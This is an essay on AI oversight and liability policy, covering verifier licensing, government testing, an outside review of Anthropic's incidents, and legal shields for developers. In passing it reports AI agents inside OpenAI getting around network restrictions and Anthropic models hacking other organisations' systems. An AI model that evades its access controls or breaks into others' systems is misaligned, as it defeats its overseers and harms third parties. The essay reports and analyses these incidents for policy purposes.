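The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the verifiers themselves a kind of shield. A verifier would lose its licence if models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This would reward verifiers for writing problems down. They might also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and officials would have to work out which ones mattered.

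### "Tested by the government"

Developers often cite official tests as a reason to trust them. In September 2025, OpenAI published an account of how the American and British testing bodies had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. The American testers found two serious security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The British testers tried to get past the product's safeguards against biological misuse. This was useful work on particular dangers, but it did not cover how OpenAI controlled agents inside the company.

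OpenAI's proposed federal framework, published in June 2026, listed developers' work with both testing bodies and their signing of the EU code among the "building blocks" of an existing safety framework. At about that time, agents inside OpenAI were getting around network restrictions, and the company did not yet understand what was happening. OpenAI may have described the tests accurately, but a reader could easily have taken them as evidence about the whole company.

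In September, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile, openly partisan column, argues that METR is not independent, partly because it grew out of a research centre led by a former colleague of Amodei. Personal ties are worth disclosing, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic since then. The review's narrow scope is a better reason for caution, because an investigation of four known incidents can explain them without showing how many others there were.

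The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the MisAnthropic Statement on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The statement includes the sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. They accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly retreating from its commitments.

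At least one of the charges is easy to confirm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

Anthropic had already defended its record in September, before the statement appeared, claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointing to its own tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises Amodei's later reply to another critic, which listed costly decisions, including support for SB 53 and a delay to the Mythos model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) notes that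 Anthropic has also asked for a law requiring independent evaluators who could publish their disagreements with a developer. A company that wanted only the appearance of approval would have little reason to ask for that. None of this settles whether Anthropic is safe, and the statement does not show that outside testing misled any investor.

Bank regulators forbid banks to reveal their supervisory ratings, which limits the use of supervision as advertising. An AI agency could likewise forbid a developer to announce that examiners had raised no objection. SB 813 contains a milder measure, a notice on a state website that the auditing criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers are likely to read it.

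### When protection makes people safer

The best defence of legal shields is that companies need a reason to be open. A developer that tells its examiner about a near miss creates a document that someone could later use to sue it. If openness can only hurt the company, its lawyers will tell staff to write less down and answer only the question asked. Examiners would then learn less, even with the legal right to see everything.

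Pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. Rewarding pilots for disclosing problems gives the supervisor more information. The original SB 813 would instead have rewarded developers for passing a check, which encourages companies to look for an easy examiner.

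Protection from lawsuits can also be compatible with safety if the supervisor demands at least the precautions that the threat of a lawsuit would have produced, such as human approval in the hospital example. The developer should lose the protection if it withheld something important. A substantial change to the model should also end the protection, because the examiner reviewed a different product. Victims also need another source of compensation. The Price-Anderson Act limits what the owners of American nuclear plants must pay after an accident, but makes them jointly provide about $16 billion for the victims.

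Without these conditions, a shield mainly transfers risk from the developer to people who never agreed to bear it. A new AI supervisor would struggle to meet the conditions because it would need years to learn which precautions to demand, while developers changed their models every few months. In the meantime, legislators who want candour could offer lower fines and confidentiality to developers that report problems early, without limiting victims' right to sue.

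Keeping the right to sue matters most for harms a developer can afford to pay for. The threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once the damage would bankrupt the company, so preventing the largest disasters depends much more on whether the supervisor acts in time.
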